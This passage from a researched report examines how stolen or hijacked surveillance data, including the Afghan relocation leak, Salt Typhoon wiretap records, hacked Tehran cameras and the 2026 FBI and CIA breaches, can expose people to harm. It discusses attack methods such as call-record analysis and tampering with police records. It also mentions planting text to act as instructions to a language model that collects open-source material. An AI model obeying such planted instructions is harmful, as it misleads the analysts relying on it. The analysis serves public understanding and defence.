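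Rimmer then concluded that a shortage of data was not holding the Taliban back. They had inherited payroll, pension, bank and medical records for the Afghan army and police. One American-funded pay system held about half a million records with at least 40 fields each, including relatives, tribal elders and a number linking the person to a biometric profile. He wrote that all the former government's biometric data is "believed to have transferred" to the Taliban.

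Evidence suggests that the Taliban have used such records and devices. Human Rights Watch found that the Taliban used employment files to identify people for arrest and execution in 2021. In 2016, insurgents stopped a bus and used a fingerprint scanner to pick out soldiers. These cases show that an enemy can use a government's surveillance system to identify targets, though they do not establish how much of the inherited biometric data the Taliban can search today.

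Rimmer thought local knowledge made the British list even less valuable, because neighbours usually knew who had worked for foreigners. Some entries barely contained enough information to identify anyone. He also found no clear evidence that the Taliban had the list. If they did obtain it, he thought it would be a "piece of a puzzle" and would be highly unlikely to prompt them to act against someone.

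The High Court treated the review as decisive when it lifted the order. Healey relied on the review when he closed the secret route, though he also cited cost, fairness and accountability to Parliament. Rimmer had said that he could not rule out added danger. He also suggested that the government might have made the list more attractive to the Taliban by going to such lengths to hide it.

### Gaps in the review

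Rimmer's argument is stronger for former Afghan soldiers and police, whose government had kept detailed files on them, than for people whose main link was to Britain. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Rimmer answered questions about drivers, mechanics and other locally employed civilians. He said that he had been neither asked nor equipped to assess each group separately, and that the Taliban already had a lot of information about people who had supported foreign forces. He had not checked how many of those on the list appeared in that information.

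The Triples were members of two Afghan units that worked closely with British special forces. Rimmer agreed that the Taliban would probably give them priority if they wanted revenge. Britain held payment records that were evidence of some members' service. The ministry had wrongly refused many of their applications and later reversed 884 of those decisions. These errors may have left some men who were at unusual risk in Afghanistan.

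The list could also have helped the Taliban find people they had already identified. An army payroll from 2020 might give a soldier's old address, while an application from late 2021 might give the phone number he used in hiding. Rimmer noted that frightened people moved regularly, which would make recent contact details more useful. Some applicants had also falsely claimed to have worked with British forces. Rimmer thought their neighbours would know the truth, but a Taliban official in another province might believe the claim.

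### Testimony and survey evidence of reprisals

Only one of Rimmer's sources, Person A, told him that the Taliban were running a campaign of revenge. She said a unit called Yarmouk 60 hunted Afghans who had served with British special forces. Rimmer told the committee that he took her account seriously and presented it to ministers as a case of "What if we are wrong?", but that he could not corroborate it. Secrecy limited his search because some of the people he interviewed did not know about the leak and he could not tell them.

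The Defence Committee considered the review coherent and independent but concluded that it should not be treated as final. The committee had received a wider range of evidence that the Taliban were still targeting Afghans linked to Britain, or were targeting them more often.

The largest published set of individual accounts comes from a survey by the charity Refugee Legal Support with researchers at Lancaster and York universities. Of the 350 respondents, 231 said the ministry had told them their data had leaked. Lancaster University's *Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak* reports that 200 of those 231, or 87 percent, described risks to themselves or threats to their families. Sara de Jong, one of the researchers, appeared at the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) session in December.

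Forty-nine of the 231 said relatives or colleagues had been killed because of the leak, according to Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach*. Of these, 28 reported a relative's death and 21 a colleague's (Byline Times, 2026). More than 40 percent had received death threats. A former special forces soldier described a search of his home and attacks on his family.

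These answers are good evidence that many people on the list live in fear and that some have suffered violence, but much weaker evidence that the leak caused 49 deaths. Two respondents may have reported the same colleague, and people who had lost someone may have been more likely to answer. The list was confidential, so the researchers probably could not have drawn a random sample from it. Most respondents would have learned of the leak only in July 2025, and some may then have linked it to an earlier death. Relatives have no way to know which file, informer or neighbour led the killers to the victim.

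### Why the added harm is hard to measure

A leak's added harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. When an adversary already has other records, that difference can be small on average but very large for a few people.

Suppose that a leaked list names 1,000 people and that the adversary has already identified 950 of them from other files. Suppose also that an identified person has a 2 percent chance of being killed in a year, compared with 0.1 percent for someone the adversary has not identified. The leak would then raise the expected number of deaths that year from about 19 to about 20. The average risk would barely change, but the 50 newly identified people would face 20 times the danger. Investigators would find about 20 deaths and have no obvious way to tell which one the leak had caused.

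With these invented numbers, Rimmer could be right about the list as a whole while some families are right about their own losses, so it matters that he did not assess groups separately. The calculation depends on how far the two sets of records overlap, and the Taliban control one of them. It leaves out people who were already known but became easier to find because of the leak.

A comparison of death rates between people on the list and similar Afghans who were not on it would be hard to interpret. People applied to leave partly because they were in danger, so the two groups would differ from the start. By May 2025 Britain had also relocated 16,156 people affected by the leak, putting them beyond the reach of most reprisals. A low death toll after that might mean that the list was harmless or that the evacuation had worked.

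The deaths are poorly recorded. The Taliban have suppressed the Afghan press, and Rimmer heard reports that they take victims' phones before beating them so that no video survives. Human rights groups can often establish that someone was killed but rarely why. De Jong told Forces News that affected Afghans had no central place to report threats. Even the British government therefore lacked a running count to compare with the list.

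Rimmer's evidence therefore supports his doubt about a mass campaign better than it supports any assurance to an individual. It also dates from before the leak became public, and he had warned that publicity would increase the Taliban's interest in the list. The Defence Committee recommended that the government reassess the risk to applicants periodically and report on it at least once a year. In June 2026, about 3,700 people whom Britain had accepted for relocation were believed to still be in Afghanistan. The ministry had stopped helping people leave that April and expected them to reach a third country on their own within 12 months.

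## Wiretap systems, phone records and cameras used by intruders

The OPM files and the Afghan spreadsheet began to go out of date as soon as they left their owners' computers. An intruder who keeps access to a wiretap system, a phone company's call records or a city's street cameras can get new information every day about where people are or whom they are talking to. In Mexico City and Tehran, according to officials, someone used such access to help find and kill people.

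### Salt Typhoon and the phone companies

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US officials say works for the Chinese government. Its intrusions into telephone companies became public in 2024, but the FBI has traced them to at least 2019, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). In a joint statement on November 13, 2024, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) said the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the intruders had also copied "certain information" that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

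The call records account for most of the victims. A call record gives the date, time and recipient of a call or text but not its content. Fortune (2025) put the number of intercepted records at more than a million. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said that the group had stolen information from "well over a million Americans directly", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts* (2026). His figure implies a much larger loss than Fortune's, because one person can generate thousands of call records.

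The group obtained the content of calls and texts from far fewer people. Fortune (2024) reports that the group targeted more than 100 Americans in this way, including Donald Trump. Earlier press reports, cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024), put the number at about 150. According to Fortune, the FBI contacted people targeted in this way, but officials left it to the phone companies to notify customers.

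Estimates of how many organisations were affected vary widely because they count different things. Fortune reported that the White House confirmed in December 2024 that a ninth US telecom company had been hacked. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) still gives the figure as "at least nine", including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. With foreign companies included, the total was already about 80 by the end of 2024. The FBI later said the campaign had hit at least 200 American organisations in various industries, according to the Daily Herald's *FBI warns Chinese hacking campaign has expanded, reaching 80 countries*. The FBI also notified at least 600 organisations that the group had shown interest in their systems, though the group didn't necessarily get into all of them. Montgomery (2026), a retired US rear admiral, told Congress in April that the exact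 number of compromised telecom companies was still unconfirmed.

The attribution to China is strong by the standards of espionage cases. In August 2025 the US issued a technical advisory with its Five Eyes intelligence partners and agencies from several other countries, including Germany, Japan and Finland. It named three Chinese companies that had allegedly taken part and said they served the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security. Some of the co-signers may have relied on American evidence, but they had little reason to accuse China publicly if they found that evidence weak. Chinese officials call the allegations disinformation, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

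### What a list of wiretaps reveals

US phone companies must be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it. The systems they use for this also store the wiretap requests, and Defense One reports that Salt Typhoon breached these systems at several companies. The list of tapped numbers could be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the calls themselves.

Suppose the FBI is tapping the phone of a Chinese agent in Houston. If the agent's superiors find the number on the list of tapped numbers, they can bring the agent home or have the agent stay and say misleading things on the phone. If the number isn't there, they learn that the FBI may not suspect the agent, much as a missing OPM record could point to a CIA officer. A missing number is weaker evidence than a listed one, because the FBI can watch someone without a wiretap.

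Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, told The Washington Post that the hackers had taken call records and some law enforcement directives. These showed them who was calling whom and whom the US suspected of spying. Landau (2025), a cybersecurity professor at Tufts University, concludes in *The FBI's Dangerous Failure to Adapt to the Digital Age* that Beijing learned which of its spies the US had exposed, and calls this "a counterintelligence coup". This is plausible, but neither Leatherman nor Landau cites an agent who escaped because of the theft.

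The extent of the loss is least clear for the most important orders the wiretap systems handle, those under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers suspected foreign agents. In December 2024 a senior FBI official would not say which systems governed by that law the intruders had reached. The FBI also declined to say whether they had accessed classified material, ASIS International reports.

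Officials have described copying and eavesdropping, which are confidentiality failures. They have not mentioned false or altered wiretap orders or documented any use of AI. Machtinger expects China to keep the data "in perpetuity" and combine it with everything else it has stolen, though he said the FBI does not know exactly what China intends. AI would be well suited to joining a million people's call records to the OPM clearance files, but it is only a presumption that China has used it for this.

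### Disagreement over whether the intruders have left

AT&T and Verizon say their networks are now secure. Both hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to assess the networks after the intrusions, and both have refused to give Congress the results. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complains in the committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* that the companies gave no compelling reason for withholding the assessments. The companies could presumably have shown them to senators in private, even if they contain details that would help another attacker.

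Government officials have also given different answers. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*, Leatherman described the hackers as "largely contained" and "dormant". Senator Mark Warner said in December 2025 that he believed they were still inside and that different agencies had given him conflicting information, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government* (2025). In February 2026 Machtinger said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing", CyberScoop (2026) reports. These statements may describe the same situation, since a dormant intruder isn't stealing anything but could start again.

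Many of the breached systems lacked proper logs of device activity, a weakness that also hampered the OPM investigation. Jeff Greene, then a senior CISA official, said in December 2024 that the government could not be sure it had evicted the hackers because it still did not know the scope of what they were doing.

In June 2022, well before the intrusions became public, a report that CISA had commissioned found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecom networks. The agency withheld the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had used one of the weaknesses it identified for early reconnaissance, but not to get into US networks. Fixing that weakness alone would not have kept them out. Broader standards might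 have done more, since Machtinger blames the intrusions on basic security failings. But the hackers had been active since 2019, and some were probably already inside.

### A cartel's hacker in Mexico City

An intruder can do serious harm with far fewer than a million people's records. In June 2025 the US Justice Department's inspector general published *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects*, a partly redacted review of how the FBI protects its work from surveillance. The audit describes an incident from the investigation of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the former leader of Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel. It places the incident in 2018, while CNN's Lyngaas, in *Mexican drug cartel used hacker to track FBI official*, dates the surveillance to "2018 or earlier".

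Someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker had watched people enter and leave the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out several who might interest the cartel, including the FBI's assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the attaché's phone number to obtain the phone's location and a list of calls made and received. The hacker also used the city's camera system to follow the attaché and identify the people the attaché met. The cartel used this information to intimidate potential sources and cooperating witnesses, and killed some of them.

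The phone data and the cameras would have complemented each other. A call record shows that two phones were in contact, but not who was holding them. Cameras could show the faces of the people the attaché met, and a viewer could use the attaché's phone location to choose which cameras to check. An informant who left their phone at home would not appear in that day's call records, but a camera could still film the meeting.

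This account comes from three sources: the cartel-linked person described the hacker and the phone data, the FBI described the use of the cameras, and the case agent described the killings. The audit omits the victims' names, the number of deaths and how the agent connected the deaths to the surveillance. The account deserves some weight because an official watchdog that interviewed 79 FBI officials thought it sound enough to publish. But the part about the phone rests on one person with ties to a criminal organisation, and the hacker remains unidentified.

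It is also unclear whether the hacker broke into anything. Reuters corrected the headline of *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025), changing "hacked phones" to "used phone data". The hacker might have bought the records or paid an official for access. The audit's account does not mention AI, and the hacker would not have needed it, because one person watching screens could follow a single known official.

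The inspector general mainly criticized the FBI's response to this kind of threat. After a warning in December 2022, the FBI formed a team of senior officials to find its vulnerabilities. The team documented its analysis on a single page of general points, which left out most of a far more detailed study that the FBI's Counterintelligence Division had already made of how surveillance could expose a typical case. The FBI replied that the page was only an outline and that it would document how it had dealt with each vulnerability. It neither accepted nor rejected the audit's four recommendations, but said it would take corrective action.

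### Tehran's traffic cameras

On February 28, 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in Tehran. Two days later the Financial Times reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras and had been watching through them for years. The version of the report carried by The News (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, cites two unnamed sources who said that the footage went to servers in Israel, some of them in Tel Aviv. The Week (2026) notes that Iran's government had been using the same cameras to identify and track protesters and opponents.

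The cameras reportedly helped Israel learn the routines of the people around Khamenei. According to Lawfare, one showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers liked to park. Berman's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* describes how algorithms turned this kind of data into "pattern-of-life" models of the top bodyguards, or records of their usual movements and habits. Guards who park in the same places every day can reveal where a leader is, even if he hides his own movements.

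According to Lawfare's summary of the Financial Times report, the cameras had a narrower role on the day of the strike. Intelligence officials had already learned that Khamenei would meet senior officials at his compound that Saturday morning, and live information from the cameras and hacked mobile phone networks confirmed that the meeting was going ahead. Michigan Public (2026) reports a stronger claim by a senior Israeli defence official that Israel located Khamenei thanks to the hacked cameras. According to Berman, the CIA also had human intelligence on him. The cameras probably contributed to his death, but these accounts do not show whether the strike would have failed without them.

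The sources mostly come from one side of the war. Kharade (2026), in *Israel Used Hacked Traffic Cameras, Mobile Networks To Track Khamenei*, notes that the Financial Times cited current and former Israeli intelligence officials, among others. The defence official's statement supports the account but is not much more independent. Israeli officials would know what happened, but they have reasons to exaggerate. A story about hacked cameras could frighten Iran's remaining leaders and draw attention away from human informants. It therefore seems likely that Israel had access to some of the cameras, but less certain that it had access to "nearly all" of them for years.

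Earlier wartime uses of hacked cameras make the Tehran report more believable. Landau wrote in 2025 that Iranian hackers had used Israeli home security cameras to improve missile targeting, and that Russia had used a similar technique against sites in Kyiv.

The Tehran case also has the best evidence that intruders used AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras to track Khamenei* cites a Financial Times report that Israel used AI and advanced algorithms to analyse large volumes of data on Iran's leaders. The claim is plausible because people could not review years of footage from a whole city by hand. The cartel's hacker had to pick out one official to follow. AI makes it more worthwhile to steal an entire city's footage, because software can search it later for people who seemed unimportant when they were filmed.

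### The dispute over built-in police access

The wiretap systems that Salt Typhoon breached exist because of a US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994. It requires phone companies to help police intercept communications when a court has authorised it. Congress passed it because digital and wireless phones were making authorised surveillance harder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology*. Many other countries have similar laws.

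Critics argue that access built for police also creates access for intruders. CALEA requires companies to maintain a means of listening to their own customers, and an intruder who takes control of it can use it without a court order. The US privacy group EPIC (2025) wrote that Salt Typhoon succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA had forced companies to create. Senator Cantwell made a similar claim at a December hearing (Cantwell, 2025, *Senator Cantwell Opening Statement and Q&A*). "Once you build a surveillance system, you can't control who will use it," the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about the Mexico City case in *Surveillance Used by a Drug Cartel*.

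The FBI's account of the intrusions contradicts part of this argument. In December 2024 a senior official said the wiretap systems were one of several targets and not necessarily the hackers' first way in. At two of the companies, forensic analysis showed that the hackers had been elsewhere in the network before they moved to the wiretap system. EPIC's claim is therefore too strong, at least for those two companies. CALEA also does little to explain the theft of more than a million people's call records, because phone companies would keep such records for billing anyway.

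However, the FBI's reply does not address what the hackers found in the wiretap systems, which was a collection of requests showing whom the government was watching. Without CALEA, companies would still have received court orders, but probably would not have had a standard system for carrying them out. So the evidence that built-in access made a break-in more damaging is stronger than the evidence that it made one easier. Moving the records from phone companies to the police would not solve this problem, since the FBI had its own breach in 2026.

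The case for keeping built-in access is that police with a court order sometimes need to hear a suspect's calls, so it is better to secure the system than to remove it. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, ruled that CALEA also obliges companies to protect their networks from unauthorised interception, and proposed that they verify their security plans every year. EPIC supported the ruling despite its criticism of the wiretap system. The FCC overturned these measures in November 2025, saying that they relied partly on flawed legal analysis and that the proposed requirements were ineffective. The reversal weakens the case for built-in access, which depends on companies keeping intruders out.

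End-to-end encryption scrambles calls and messages so that only the people communicating can understand them. A hacker inside the phone company gets nothing readable, but neither do police who go to the company with a court order, which is why the FBI long opposed the widespread use of such encryption, according to Landau. Salt Typhoon appears to have shifted the official position. The US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand now advise telecom operators to encrypt traffic end to end as far as possible, and Machtinger listed end-to-end encryption among "fundamental" security practices in 2026. This advice is hard to reconcile with a requirement that every message be readable on demand, though it doesn't settle whether companies should have to keep a way in for police.

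Encryption also would not have protected the FBI's informants in Mexico City, because the hacker used the attaché's call list and location, not the content of any call. Landau describes an earlier case in which call records alone were probably enough to expose informants. In 2011 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, obtained phone companies' records in Beirut and looked for small sets of people who called only one another. It caught a group of CIA informants, whose attempt to keep their contacts separate from the rest of their lives had made them stand out in the records.

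## The 2026 breaches at the FBI and a US intelligence system

In September 2026 a criminal group claimed to have taken records on almost every FBI agent from the bureau's jobs website. In November, four days apart, news organisations reported two more intrusions, one into the FBI's national police database and the other into a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. There is much less evidence about these three events than about the OPM theft or the Afghan spreadsheet. No government body has published an investigation of any of them, and most of the details come from the hackers or from officials who spoke anonymously.

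### The theft from the FBI's jobs website

On September 22, a picture of a Pokémon replaced the FBI's images on FBIjobs.gov. The Pokémon is the mascot of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and extorts its victims. The group said it had information on applicants and on current and former employees (Greig, 2026, *FBI investigating alleged ShinyHunters breach of its jobs site*). It threatened to leak the data unless the FBI took down a public notice about the group. It also gave a sample of 5,000 agent records to 404 Media and several other news outlets. The group claimed to have two terabytes of data in total (Sabin, 2026, *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk*).

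In its May notice, the FBI warned that such groups' claims might be "exaggerated" and that hackers sometimes pretend to hold compromising information to get paid (Sherman, 2026, *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*). ShinyHunters therefore had reason both to prove that its data was real and to overstate how much it held. The sample is decent evidence that the group stole something substantial, but poor evidence for the claim about "almost ALL FBI Agents", because the group chose which records to hand over.

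An FBI spokesperson confirmed only that the bureau was "aware of claims regarding unauthorized activity affecting FBIjobs.gov" and was investigating, and did not answer Greig's other questions. The portal for special agent applications was still down the next morning. The Associated Press also described the breach as "apparent" at that point, in *FBI investigates apparent breach of its jobs website* (ABC News, 2026).

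According to Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, investigators have since arrested several people, including a cybersecurity expert from Canada. Sabin reports that the group had not leaked the data as of November 21. The arrests may have helped prevent a leak, but they do not prove that police have every copy. Former officials had warned in September that the group might sell the records to other hackers or use them to target agents in the field, including undercover agents.

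### What a foreign service could do with the staff records

The sample included analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance, according to *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such analysts are likely to use the surveillance systems that a foreign intelligence service would most like to get into. The service could try to recruit them or steal their passwords.

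Three days after the hackers defaced the site, Sherman called the breach a counterintelligence disaster because records on thousands of FBI employees, including new hires and people in sensitive roles, would be very valuable to a foreign adversary. The records on new hires are a particular loss because an analyst who left university in 2024 would not appear in the clearance files stolen from OPM a decade earlier. China, if it holds those files, may have had no record of that person. For older staff, the two sets of records would complement each other, since the clearance files describe a person's debts and relatives while the FBI records show what the person works on now.

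The argument depends on the data reaching a foreign service, and there is no public evidence that it has. ShinyHunters is a criminal group that wants money, although a foreign service could buy the records or steal them from the group. "Disaster" is therefore a fair description of what could follow, but no one has shown that it has happened. The breach already affects the FBI's work, because the bureau cannot safely send an undercover agent back into the field assuming that no one hostile has the agent's file.

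The bureau may also lack the people to deal with this. Sabin cites an NPR estimate from October that the FBI's 56 field offices had filled only 50 to 60 percent of their counterintelligence positions. Counterintelligence staff would normally look for signs that a foreign service was approaching a colleague.

### The intrusion into the police database

The FBI maintains the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database for local, state and federal police. It includes records on fugitives, missing people, criminal histories and stolen property, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026), an Associated Press story. Sabin also lists suspected terrorists, people under protection orders and people who appear to have broken immigration laws. The NCIC is a surveillance system in the sense used here, although nothing published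 about the breach describes it as an AI system. Software that looks for wanted people or stolen cars needs a list like this to check against.

CNN reported the intrusion on Friday, November 20, and sources told CNN and the Associated Press that it had happened the day before. The Associated Press's only source was not authorised to speak publicly. The FBI declined to comment that weekend, but President Trump told Fox News that the hack was "not good". At a press conference on November 24, FBI director Kash Patel acknowledged an active investigation (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*). He would not say who was responsible or what they had obtained.

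The investigation is on record, but the size of the breach is unknown. Sabin points out that a breach of the NCIC doesn't necessarily mean hackers reached or stole the whole database. The breach happened during a wave of computer outages in government and business, which administration officials blamed on routine upgrades and security fixes. The Associated Press found no immediate sign of a connection.

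This was at least the FBI's third incident of 2026, though Greig counts it as the second. In February the bureau began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps, and it later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). That breach exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026).

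Even a partial copy of the NCIC could be useful to criminals. A fugitive could check whether there was a warrant for their arrest, and a smuggling gang could find out which of its members it was no longer safe to send across a border. In August, a ransomware attack on the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives reached similar records. The bureau said the affected system contained information about targets of its investigations.

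### If someone had changed a record

There is no public report that the intruders altered, added or deleted records in the NCIC, but the FBI has not publicly ruled it out. The same uncertainty applied to the OPM files, but a false entry in the NCIC could do harm much sooner, because police routinely check it during traffic stops to see whether a car is stolen or a driver is wanted.

Suppose an officer stops a van and checks its plate. The NCIC lists the van as stolen and its driver as wanted for armed robbery. The officer will probably call for help and may approach with a weapon drawn. If an intruder had faked that record, the driver would be in danger before anyone had checked it.

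The NCIC's rules provide some protection, because a record alone does not give police probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest or search. According to an FBI overview that Sabin cites, officers must first verify the information with the agency that entered it. If the van's record named a police department in Ohio, the officer would have to confirm the theft with that department, which would presumably find no such case. To get past this check, an intruder would also have to falsify the department's files or deceive whoever answered the query. The check helps prevent a wrongful arrest, but it does less to calm the first minutes of the stop.

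The check does not protect against deleted records, because an officer can only verify a match and a deleted record produces none. If an intruder had deleted the driver's warrant, or the entry for a missing child in the back of the van, the officer would see nothing unusual and let the van go. The department that entered the record might eventually notice the gap by comparing its own files with the database, but that could be long after the van had left.

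For this reason, a deletion would probably go unnoticed for longer than an invented record. The FBI could look for both by comparing the database with an older copy. It would also need reliable logs of who made each change, because police forces across the country routinely add and remove entries. Nobody has said publicly whether those logs exist or whether the intruders could have tampered with them.

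### The open-source intelligence system

On November 24, The New York Times reported that hackers had breached an unclassified open-source intelligence system that serves the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies. Open-source intelligence is information that analysts draw from public and commercial material, such as news, satellite imagery and paid data feeds.

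The evidence for this breach is somewhat better than for the NCIC one. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who confirmed the breach and another who said the disruption was over. *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (Inquisitr, 2026) quotes a CIA official acknowledging "a disruption to an unclassified network" and an ODNI official denying any disruption to "critical capabilities or classified systems". Neither official was named, and the CIA declined to comment to CNN. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said the exposure was limited.

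According to all of these accounts, no classified information was involved. A later headline in The Jerusalem Post called the CIA and FBI systems "classified", but the Reuters story beneath it described them only as sensitive.

The loss could still matter, because a record of what analysts do with public material is not public. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that anyone who could see the analysts' searches would get "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". Suppose the system's records show 40 searches in a month about one Chinese shipyard and none about another, where the Chinese navy is building something it wants to hide. Chinese intelligence would learn that the first yard needs better concealment and that the second has escaped attention.

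Bernstein was describing what such systems hold in general. Officials have not said whether the exposed data included search histories, so the loss could be as minor as a collection of news articles or as serious as a list of topics the CIA is worried about. The exposure could be "limited" in either case, since a list of topics would be a very small file.

There is no public report that the intruders altered anything in this system. If they had, the harm would probably have come more slowly than with the NCIC. An analyst who read a doctored article might put it in an assessment, and the error would then reach officials who had never seen the original. Analysts can check some of this material more easily than police records because they can often find the same article or image elsewhere. An adversary can also try to mislead analysts without breaking in, by publishing material for the system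 to collect, such as false information or text meant to act as instructions to a language model.

Such systems are hard to isolate. Bernstein noted that they have to stay open to the public internet to work, whereas a classified network can be cut off from it. Keeping the system unclassified and separate seems to have limited the damage, if the officials are right that the intruders got no further.

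### The attribution to China

On December 4, The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had most likely carried out both November intrusions and one at the Department of Agriculture, and had used an AI hacking tool. US officials were now "more confident" of the link, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). The attribution does not cover the theft from the FBI's jobs website.

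YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) summarises the three kinds of evidence the officials gave the Times: the use of this particular tool, other forensic details from the intrusions, and the choice of targets. The tool is weak evidence by itself, because Microsoft has tracked its use by two North Korean groups and two criminal gangs as well as two Chinese state groups.

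SpyCloud, a Texas security company, found that activity on a server the hackers appeared to be renting matched the working day in China. This does little to distinguish between the suspects, because North Korea is one hour ahead of China and one of the two criminal gangs is based in Cambodia, which is one hour behind.

The CIA's system has no obvious cash value, so an attack on it fits espionage better than crime. The other targets are more ambiguous, because criminals would also want a database of warrants, and the Agriculture Department's systems handle payments to farmers. The strongest evidence may therefore be the forensic details, which the officials did not make public.

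No US agency had publicly blamed China by the evening of December 4. Anonymous officials did, but they called the hackers only "China-affiliated", which could mean the Ministry of State Security, the military or a private contractor. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. In the Salt Typhoon case, by contrast, the US and its allies signed a technical advisory and named three companies.

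Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said Beijing opposed "the dissemination of disinformation for political purposes" and the use of cybersecurity "to smear China". This is China's usual general denial, and it doesn't address the evidence. But US officials have also had to correct themselves. In August the Justice Department revised an announcement about a Chinese hacking contractor, according to YAC News, to say that the contractor's tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not breached them.

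Chinese involvement is plausible and perhaps likely, since the officials have seen evidence that the public has not, but it is far from established. The purpose of the breaches is even less clear. IANS reports that officials still did not know how serious the breaches were, or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier campaigns.

### What the AI tool reportedly changed

Israel reportedly used AI to analyse data after gaining access to cameras in Tehran, while the November attackers reportedly used AI to break in. According to Reuters, the tool can automate attacks and let hackers target many organisations in quick succession.

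The best available figure for the tool's speed comes from an FBI alert of November 13. According to YAC News' summary of the alert, attackers in some intrusions gained administrator-level access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The alert also said that criminals and state groups had been using the tool since at least August, against targets in ten sectors including government and defence. The FBI issued the alert six days before the reported attack on its own database.

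Three hours leaves little time for people to respond. OPM, by contrast, watched its first intruder for about two months before removing it over a long weekend. An attacker who started at midnight and moved at the reported speed could have administrator access before the morning shift arrived, and might then be able to edit records as well as copy them. But the three-hour figure describes the fastest cases, and nobody has published how long the intrusions into the NCIC or the CIA's system took.

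Officials and researchers told the Times that it was unusual for Chinese operators to succeed in so many break-ins at once. An AI tool that lets a small team attack several agencies in parallel would explain this. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said China's security services keep long lists of targets and are often among the first to use new tools.

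Several groups could instead have used the same tool independently, in which case the November intrusions would not be one campaign. Another possible explanation is that the agencies were easy to get into. According to a Government Accountability Office report from earlier in 2026 that Sabin cites, 13 of the government's 24 major agencies had acknowledged significant flaws in the controls that protect their computer systems. A patient hacker might have found those weaknesses without a fast tool, though it would have taken longer.

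## Staff, contractors and suppliers with inside access

A police officer with a database account can look someone up and sell the result without having to hack in. In China and Russia, people openly advertise this service. Insiders can also do serious harm without being paid. Companies that supply AI models to armed forces have a form of inside access too.

### Lookups for sale in China

Chinese data sellers run searchable collections of personal records known as SGKs, from a Chinese term for "social engineering database". Many work through automated accounts on the messaging app Telegram. Lyons reported in The Register, a technology news site, that a basic query costs between $1 and $5 and searches data from past breaches. The records include bank details, health records, criminal cases and face scans. On some services, a buyer can find a person's name from a detail that would not normally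 identify anyone.

Premium lookups are a more serious problem. The Texas security company SpyCloud tracks dozens of these services. SpyCloud's *What's Inside the Massive Chinese Data Leak* describes how corrupt insiders in Chinese police and security agencies, banks and technology companies fetch sensitive records for a higher price. The buyer presumably gets a current record, as Salt Typhoon did, rather than an ageing copy like the OPM files.

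Inside access is central to the Chinese market, according to SpyCloud's researchers in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 1.11.25* (2025). They expected to find breached databases like those criminals trade elsewhere, but found that Chinese sellers depended much more on lasting access to the source, often through an insider.

Brokers recruit these insiders with advertisements for "friends" who work in government. *How Chinese insiders exploit the country's national surveillance state*, an online post quoting The Register, gives the promised pay as 20,000 to 70,000 yuan a day, or about $2,700 to $9,700. Some brokers also claim to have formal contracts with China's three big telecom companies. Both claims come from advertising, and brokers have reason to exaggerate them. SpyCloud also sells protection against stolen data, so it benefits from alarm. The trade's existence is much better supported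 than the pay figures, because the researchers could watch the services operate and see sample results.

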